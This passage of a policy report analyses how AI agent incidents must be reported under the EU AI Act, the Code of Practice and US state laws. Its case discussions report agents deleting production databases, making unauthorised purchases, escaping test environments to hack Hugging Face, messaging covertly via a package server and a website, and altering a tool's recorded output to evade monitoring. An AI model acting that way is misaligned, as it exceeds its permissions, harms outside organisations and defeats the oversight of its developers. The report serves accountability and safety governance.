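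One agent incident can involve both reporting routes, because different companies often supply the model and the agent built on it. In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic would have had to consider Article 55 for the model, and Cursor's maker would have had to consider Article 73 for the agent. PocketOS was the deployer, and both duties fall mainly on providers. But a provider may first hear of an incident from a deployer, and the Article 73 deadline can start running when the deployer becomes aware of it. Providers should therefore require their customers to report incidents to them quickly.

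### What makes an incident serious

Under Article 3(49), an AI system's malfunction or other incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four consequences. Many terms in this definition are vague or undefined, and industry has criticised this, according to DLA Piper (2025). In September 2025, after the Act's August deadline, the Commission published draft guidance that proposes how to interpret them.

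| Consequence in Article 3(49) | Commission's reading in the draft |
|---|---|
| (a) Death or serious harm to a person's health | Serious harm includes life-threatening injury, impairment of a body function, and a new or longer hospital stay |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Infrastructure is critical if an essential service depends on it; the disruption must be both serious and irreversible |
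| (c) Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only infringements that significantly interfere with these rights on a large scale |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property harm is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose; permanence, livelihoods and knock-on effects also matter |

The Commission planned to apply a final version of the draft from August 2, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), so a compliance officer should check for a newer text before relying on these readings. The draft covers only Article 73. Latham & Watkins suggest that companies subject to both articles can use it as a reference point for Article 55, but it doesn't bind the AI Office on that article.

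#### Causation

Under the draft, an AI system caused the harm if the harm would probably not have occurred in the same form without it. An indirect link is enough, such as when a system misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

The Commission would exclude incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. A provider could claim this exclusion when a person approved the agent's action, as Alexey Grigorev did before the DataTalks.Club deletion. Approval alone should not end the assessment, because people often approve an agent's suggestion without fully understanding it, and a regulator could reasonably treat the mistake as foreseeable.

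#### Near misses

The definition requires an actual consequence, so a near miss is not a serious incident. The altered version of Amazon Q, for example, would not qualify if its destructive instructions harmed nobody.

The Code of Practice gives near misses a smaller role. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that they can give a provider grounds to reassess its safety framework. A provider that reports a serious incident must also eventually describe any connected patterns it has detected, and this description can include data on near misses. The provider therefore has to keep records of events it doesn't need to report individually.

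### Deadlines and contents

The two routes have similar time limits, but the Code adds one for cybersecurity.

| Consequence | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
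| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests across several member states. Under the draft guidance, it triggers the two-day limit only if it is also a serious incident.

These limits are the latest a provider may report. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The time limit runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider therefore cannot wait for a finished root-cause analysis, but it may file an incomplete report and complete it later.

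After filing, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as alterations to consider. For an agent, alterations could also include a new system prompt or a cleared conversation history. An engineer who needs to stop an agent should save its logs and settings first if that won't prolong the harm.

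The Commission has published a separate template for general-purpose models. The initial report covers:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of its involvement
- the provider's response
- any recommendations for the authorities

If the provider lacks some of this information, it has to record that. The root-cause analysis can follow. The provider sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. The provider can group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest of them. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

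As act legal points out, the template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. A provider should state which it is, because a first-day estimate could otherwise be mistaken for a final finding.

Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But Article 73 requires the national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days, which Latham & Watkins say can include recalls and market withdrawals. Failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

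### Which duties apply now

The general-purpose route already applies, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The high-risk route probably will have no practical effect until December 2027 because of a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus.

The Omnibus delayed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The rules for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act also has a grace period for some systems, so a particular product may come under the rules on a different date.

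The start date for Article 73 itself is less clear. The postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the article's start date as August 2, 2026, so someone could argue that the duty to report has already begun.

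Article 73 probably applies to few systems so far. It covers only high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the whole legal framework for these systems as postponed. A provider whose system clearly falls under Annex III should still ask its national authority whether to report, because a voluntary report costs much less than a fine.

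### Testing a deleted database

A general-purpose coding agent is probably not high-risk, because writing and running code is not an Annex III use. The classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so the amount of damage doesn't change it. For this reason alone, Article 73 probably wouldn't cover the deletions at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, even after December 2027.

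The model's provider still has to consider Article 55, which doesn't require the agent to be high-risk. The PocketOS deletion is unlikely to meet the infrastructure test, since car-rental bookings are hardly an essential service. The property test is harder to apply because the draft's section on property doesn't mention data, and its minimum for serious damage, 5% of the purchase price, makes little sense for a database that the company built itself. But PocketOS got its data back, and permanence is one of the draft's criteria, so the deletion probably wasn't a serious incident, although the knock-on disruption to rental firms counts towards classifying it as one.

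The answer could change if the database held a hospital's patient records. Under the draft, a disruption is irreversible if essential records, such as patient data, are lost and staff cannot reliably restore or reconstruct them. A deletion that left no usable copy could meet the infrastructure test if the disruption was also serious. If a backup restored everything, the disruption would not be irreversible.

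The two-day deadline may arrive before anyone knows whether a data loss is permanent. Confirmation that PocketOS had recovered its data came three days after the deletion. A hospital in the same position would have had to treat the loss as possibly permanent at the deadline. Under the draft, the provider should then submit an initial report, which it can correct if the data is recovered.

Losing personal data could also interfere with fundamental rights, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects such data. Under the draft, the interference would have to be significant and large-scale to require a report. Deleting a few business contacts would probably not qualify, but exposing the medical records of thousands of patients might.

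### Testing a cloud outage

An outage that engineers repair is probably not "irreversible", however many people it affects. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption are:

- physical infrastructure that someone has to rebuild, or specialised equipment that is not readily available
- contaminated water, soil or air
- essential records that nobody can reliably restore
- a critical site, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace
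- a lost satellite

Of the draft's examples of irreversible disruption, an agent that manages cloud servers is most likely to cause the loss of essential records. If the agent shuts down a service for 13 hours and the data is intact when the service returns, none of the examples fits. The disruption could still be serious, because the draft's examples of serious disruption include disruption to social and economic activities. But the Commission would also require it to be irreversible, even if the outage was severe and the company had already reported it under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law.

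This leaves a gap for incidents like the AWS outage that press reports linked to Kiro. That outage is a weak candidate for a report because it was in mainland China and affected a tool for viewing costs. A similar failure that stopped a major European cloud service for a day would do far more damage, but it still might not meet the infrastructure test.

The provider would then need to check for consequences beyond the servers. If the outage delayed treatment and a patient had to stay in hospital longer as a result, that harm to health could make the outage a serious incident even though the service came back. The outage could also have destroyed property by stopping the equipment that protected it.

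Article 73 applies only if the outage also involves a high-risk AI system. For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components, such as one that controls pressure in a gas network. A coding agent that an engineer uses to change a billing tool would not normally qualify, even at a company that runs critical infrastructure.

### Testing a mistaken payment

Annex III lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, but not sending payments. A shopping or trading agent is therefore unlikely to be high-risk unless it also performs a listed task. OpenAI's Operator, which spent $31.43 on eggs without permission, would not count as high-risk, regardless of the amount.

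Financial loss is less certain to count as "harm to property". The draft's criteria suit physical things, because they refer to repair costs, purchase prices and whether the property still works. But the Commission wants its incident rules to match the OECD's framework where possible, and the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property. A provider should therefore not dismiss a large loss just because nothing physical was damaged.

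Neither the Act nor the draft sets a threshold in euros. Under the draft's criteria, a payment that the recipient returns a few days later would probably not be serious. A transfer that permanently wipes out a family's savings is more likely to count as serious than a larger one that a bank can absorb, because the criteria include the effect on people's livelihoods. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was irreversible and had a nominal value of about $441,000, but the agent's owner had paid nothing for most of the tokens, so it is unclear whether the loss would count as serious.

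### Where other EU reporting rules apply

Article 73(9) limits duplicate reporting for providers of Annex III systems who are already subject to EU rules with equivalent reporting duties. They use Article 73 only for infringements of fundamental-rights obligations and report other serious incidents under the equivalent rules.

Suppose a power company develops an Annex III system for its own network, and the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption. If NIS2 imposes equivalent duties on the company, it reports the disruption under NIS2 and doesn't file again under Article 73. If the system also infringed fundamental-rights obligations, the company would still have to report the infringement under Article 73. Article 73(10) similarly limits reporting for medical devices.

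The draft guidance also says that some incidents reported under NIS2 count as serious incidents under the AI Act. This is consistent with the point above, because an event can meet the definition in Article 3(49) even if its report goes elsewhere under Article 73(9).

The exception depends on the provider's duties, not its customer's. If a software company sells a credit-assessment agent to a bank, the bank's duty to report under DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' IT risks, doesn't automatically exempt the software company, which would need to show that it has an equivalent duty itself. Article 73(9) also doesn't narrow Article 55, so the provider of the underlying model has to make its own assessment.

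### The Hugging Face filing

OpenAI notified the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* contrasts this with two events OpenAI did not report. In one, independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. In the other, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a message board.

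Hennis says OpenAI did file a report about the German-language site. Euractiv is the better source here, because it has covered OpenAI's filings in several stories and distinguishes the three events. Hennis notes that the Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under, so he may have mistaken the Hugging Face report for one about the website.

The unreported events also don't prove that OpenAI broke the law. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says a report on RubyGems was required, but the Commission spokesperson cited by Euractiv confirmed only that OpenAI had not filed one. Euractiv calls the severity threshold unclear and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

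#### What the AI Office found insufficient

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

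According to the Euronews report, as described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests for information. The shorter account in *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) suggests that the AI Office rejected OpenAI's incident notice, but in Constantin's fuller version, the complaint was about the voluntary documents. Neither account shows that the notice was late or incomplete.

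According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office depends heavily on what providers tell it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation after an incident. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's choice. Uuk describes an open letter urging the EU to build its own capacity to verify providers' claims.

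As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on December 4, citing people familiar with the matter, that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The companies are therefore "under investigation" only in the loose sense that the Commission is asking them questions. An incident record should list the status as "information requested" until the Commission opens a formal case.

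### Did OpenAI have to report the intrusion?

Commentators disagree about whether a cyberattack counts as a serious incident, partly because the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity. Fischer and Presta argue that the definition may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the attack caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure and, in their view, no infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They acknowledge that Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but note that the guidelines are not binding.

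To support their doubt, they link to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. But the article concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, although future incidents may not be. It therefore contradicts the claim that OpenAI had no duty to report.

If the AI Office applied the draft guidance for high-risk systems, the tests for harm to property and harm to fundamental rights would both be difficult to meet. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which could count as harm to property, but it could restore the machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The agents also saw private data, which could raise a question of fundamental rights, but Hugging Face reported only limited access.

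OpenAI had good reason to report under the Code of Practice, which it signed in 2025, even if the Act's definition alone left room for doubt. The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters. A provider that had not signed the Code would have a stronger argument for not reporting.

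The date OpenAI became aware of the incident could also be disputed. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own test on July 20, so a five-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on July 25. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet, but that was before the attack and would not by itself have shown that a serious incident had occurred. To judge whether the notice was on time, the AI Office would need to compare the notice's date with OpenAI's internal messages and alerts.

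#### Whether the Act covers testing

OpenAI could have another defence, because the Act exempts research activities and the attack happened during an internal test. Constantin reports that lawyers have questioned whether the AI Office can act on such incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. It is unclear how those concepts apply to an unreleased model that damages a real company's systems.

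The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, starting with its large pre-training run. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

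The exemption may apply to some of the models in the attack but not others. OpenAI's best argument is for exempting the unreleased research model behind most of the activity. The AI Office could more easily argue that the Act applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, but it would still have to show that the model's share of the attack amounted to a serious incident or a failure to manage risk.

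## US state laws and reporting below the legal threshold

In the United States, state laws impose the AI-specific duties to report incidents, and they cover even fewer events than the EU's rules. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, no case of agents breaking out of a test environment had clearly met the reporting threshold in any of the three laws as of late November 2026. Companies have therefore mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

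### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, but only large developers face a penalty for failing to report, of up to $1 million per violation.

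A company that only uses an agent has no duty under this law. After the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic might have had to consider whether to report because it trained the model, but PocketOS and its hosting provider would not have.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
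2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also involve the model doing one of three things:

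- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Only the deception category can require a report before anyone has suffered harm.

SB 53 contains a second, slightly broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes property damage from stolen weights. That definition is part of the law's whistleblower protections, so a compliance officer should not use it to decide whether to report.

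A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office can be short, and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later.

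### New York and Illinois

Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of a safety incident, but the amended version adopts California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as very similar to those in the other two laws.

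| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred | learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

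New York's starting point comes from Hochul's signing memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer should check it against the final text. The Illinois wording comes from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The New York penalties come from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, and the Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

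When the reporting period starts can matter more than how many hours it lasts. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, engineers learn facts that make a critical safety incident reasonably likely, and at 9 a.m. on Friday the company's lawyers conclude that one occurred. The Illinois report would be due on Thursday morning, before the lawyers had finished. If New York's final text follows the memo, the New York report would be due the following Monday. A developer subject to both laws should plan for the Illinois deadline, because a slow internal review could delay New York's deadline but not Illinois's.

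Illinois also shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to have independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor might find an incident that a developer had wrongly decided not to report.

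New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such express limit, so it may also apply to developers outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify

At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to collect reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

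The law's text supports most of this conclusion. No one died or suffered a reported injury, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. Nothing published suggests damage close to $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. An earlier draft covered more hacking incidents, but lawmakers narrowed the coverage to those that cause physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

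The deception category is less clear-cut. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages through a package server without permission, and some had altered a tool's recorded output. Someone could argue that this deception undermined OpenAI's monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability.

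Anyone arguing for a report would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The known alterations were all small tests, which are weak evidence of a risk on that scale. But Snow spoke more than two weeks before outside investigators published their findings about the altered output, so his statement does not establish how the state would treat that evidence. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, has announced an investigation into the attack.

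Governor Gavin Newsom's office answered criticism by saying that SB 53 was designed to be updated. The law requires an annual review, first due by January 1, 2027, of the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who must report. The review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI itself has called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

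### Why most financial losses fall short

Known losses caused by agents are far below the $1 billion threshold. Lobstar Wilde's transfer, nominally worth $441,000, would have had to be more than 2,200 times larger to reach it. Even Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million, which involved no AI model, was less than half the threshold.

Losses from separate incidents also cannot be combined to reach the threshold, because the damage must arise from a single incident. If one model deleted the databases of a thousand companies over a year, costing each company $2 million, the losses would total $2 billion, but none of the deletions would be reportable unless the state treated them as one incident.

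The law also covers only losses that happen in certain ways. If a trading agent lost $2 billion by misreading market data while following its instructions and staying within its permissions, the loss might not qualify, because the agent would not have attacked a computer, stolen anything or clearly evaded anyone's control. If an agent stole $2 billion of cryptocurrency without human oversight, the loss would be much more likely to qualify.

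A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage under SB 53. If an agent caused $50 million in repair costs and the news reduced the company's market value by $5 billion, only the $50 million would count towards the threshold.

### Federal law and the White House accord

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape from a test environment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, that would require incident reports and override some state rules. Federal rules for particular industries may still require the harmed company to report the incident.

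The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies. In August 2026, companies met at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. The framework was not public when *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported on it, so outsiders could not check whether it covered incidents.

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

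1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

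None of these terms requires a report to a government, a victim or the public, so an incident could pass through all four layers and remain known only to the company and its auditor. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. He also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could receive incident reports, but he gave no details of its powers or members.

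### Reporting without a duty

Without a legal deadline, some companies have been slow to disclose intrusions by their agents. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, the company sent the news to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

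Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had broken into three companies, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Google says it informed the affected organisations, so they may have learned of the break-ins before the public did. An incident record should therefore give separate dates for when the company discovered the event, told the victim, told an authority and told the public.

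In another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, apparently the German-language site that they used as a message board. Mission Local reports that the incident went undisclosed until Reuters linked it to OpenAI months later. Journalists can expose some incidents this way, but a site's owner could need the information within hours, so press coverage is a poor substitute for a notice from the company.

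Hugging Face published its own disclosure on July 16, three days after cutting off the agents' access. The company did not yet know whose model was behind the attack, but the disclosure was still useful because users could already replace their access tokens.

A company that has no duty to report should still tell the victim as soon as it has good evidence that its agent entered or damaged the victim's systems. The victim may have to close an account, preserve logs that are about to expire or check whether anything has changed. The first notice should give:

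- the time of the access and the accounts or network addresses the agent used
- what the agent is known to have read, copied or changed
- whether the access has stopped
- what remains uncertain
- a named person who can answer questions

The notice should go to the victim's security team. If the company cannot find a security contact, it should try several ways of reaching the victim and confirm that someone has received the message. Sending an email to a public inbox does not confirm receipt.

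Notifying an authority is a separate decision. It makes most sense when the agent may have reached other organisations, when the victim is a public body, or when another developer's agents could cause the same harm. Public disclosure can wait until victims have secured their systems, but it should not depend on a journalist asking about the incident. A company can avoid this by setting a publication date when it sends the first notice.

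### The case for reporting near misses

Near misses can reveal a weakness before it causes a loss. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system after a researcher asked it to try. According to KQED, the model sent the message the researcher had requested, then went further and built a route to the wider internet. Three months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a different test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Developers that knew about the Mythos test could have checked their own environments for similar routes, although disclosure doesn't ensure that other companies will act.

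Industries such as aviation and nuclear power routinely collect reports of near misses to detect danger. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

#### GovAI's recommendations

In a September 2026 policy brief, the research organisation GovAI makes seven recommendations for the US state and EU reporting rules:

1. Make reporting of near misses mandatory.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
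3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

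The Hugging Face attack shows several of these gaps. OpenAI took a week to recognise the attackers as its own agents, so better ways to identify agents could have saved time. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, but a mandatory investigation could cover them. A duty to preserve data would also help with other incidents, because vendors do not always keep an agent's logs.

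The recommendations would help less with incidents like the PocketOS deletion, because they focus on frontier developers. If a coding agent nearly deletes a live database, the company using it may be the only one that knows. Unless that company has somewhere to report the event, the model's developer might never hear about it.

#### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine had reporting systems beyond independent databases. They identified seven choices that designers of reporting systems have to make, based on these industries and the wider literature. The right-hand column below gives a possible application of each choice to near misses involving agents.

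| Choice | Possible answer for agent near misses |
|---|---|
| Is the goal learning or accountability? | Learning |
| Who submits and receives reports? | Developers, companies using agents, and their employees report to a body that cannot fine them |
| Which type of incident? | Safety failures, with a link to existing channels for security flaws |
| How close must the event come to harm? | An agent took or attempted a dangerous action; a weakness alone goes elsewhere |
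| Is reporting voluntary or mandatory? | Mandatory for the most serious near misses at frontier developers; voluntary otherwise |
| Who learns the reporter's identity? | Only the receiving body |
| What happens after a report? | The body asks follow-up questions and shares lessons without naming the company |

Wei and Heim's case for several reporting channels is persuasive because different people see different parts of an event. They cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed. For an agent near miss, the user might know what they asked for, the cloud provider might know which commands ran, and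 the developer might know what the model wrote in its reasoning.

The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. There is also a confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes identifying details from reports before sharing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days, but not for crimes or accidents.

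This system would be difficult to copy for AI because only a few companies train frontier models. Thousands of pilots could have filed a given report, but a description of an AI test or model could reveal the company even if the report left out its name. The receiving body could combine several events into one lesson, or delay publication until the details no longer identify the source.

### Legal exposure, overload and help for attackers

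A regulator or an opponent in court may use a company's report of a near miss as evidence against it. California's attorney general can pass incident reports to state agencies, the legislature and the federal government, and can sue for violations of SB 53. A lawyer could therefore reasonably advise a company not to file a report that the law does not require. Wei and Heim describe this conflict between accountability and learning.

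A safe harbor could reduce this problem if it prevented authorities from using a prompt, honest report to penalize the company that filed it. The company should still be responsible for the harm and still have to tell the victim. Otherwise, it could gain immunity for a serious intrusion by reporting it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses. Forum members would have to file many of the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in keeping the requirement narrow, but the concern about volume is sound. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 recorded actions,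 most of which failed. If every failed attempt counted as a near miss, one event could generate thousands of reports.

Mandatory reporting should have a narrow trigger and require one report per event. A mandate could cover only cases in which an agent reached an outside system without permission, or in which only luck or a last-minute human intervention prevented serious damage. Developers could report routine blocked attempts as quarterly totals. The authority would also need enough technical staff to read the reports and respond to them.

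The Forum's information-sharing agreement shows the limits of voluntary channels. Forum members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. An agent that nearly deletes a customer's database by mistake does not clearly fit any of these categories. The Forum reports that the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also found the details of how the agreement is used unclear.

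The Forum also objects that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the root cause by then. Companies can avoid most of this problem by filing a short first report and correcting it later. OpenAI's apology to Australia suggests that waiting for a complete analysis can also cause problems.

Public disclosure can help attackers if it describes a flaw that others have not yet fixed or explains how an agent got past a safeguard. That is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, but it only weakly supports withholding a confidential report. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, partly because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

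Confidentiality makes it harder to tell whether companies are reporting incidents. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. A first summary with no incidents could mean that none met the threshold or that companies failed to report them. Publishing the number of reports received, including those the office rejected as below the threshold, would help outsiders tell which, without revealing how any attack worked.

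## Reporting rules for banks, markets and critical infrastructure

Banks, stock exchanges, power companies and cloud providers have to report serious failures whether or not AI was involved. These rules cover many more agent incidents than the AI laws do, because a two-hour outage or a €100,000 loss can help trigger a report. Some of the rules are based on disruption, which an agent's mistake can cause as easily as a broken server can. But rules based on unauthorised access may not cover damage an agent does with valid credentials.

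| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Reporting clock | Field for an AI cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU finance) | 20 types of financial firm | A critical service is affected, and there was malicious access or the incident meets two other thresholds | 4 hours from classification and 24 hours from awareness; then 72 hours; then one month | None; free text |
| 36-hour rule (US banks) | Banks | Material disruption of banking, actual or likely | 36 hours from the bank's determination | No set form |
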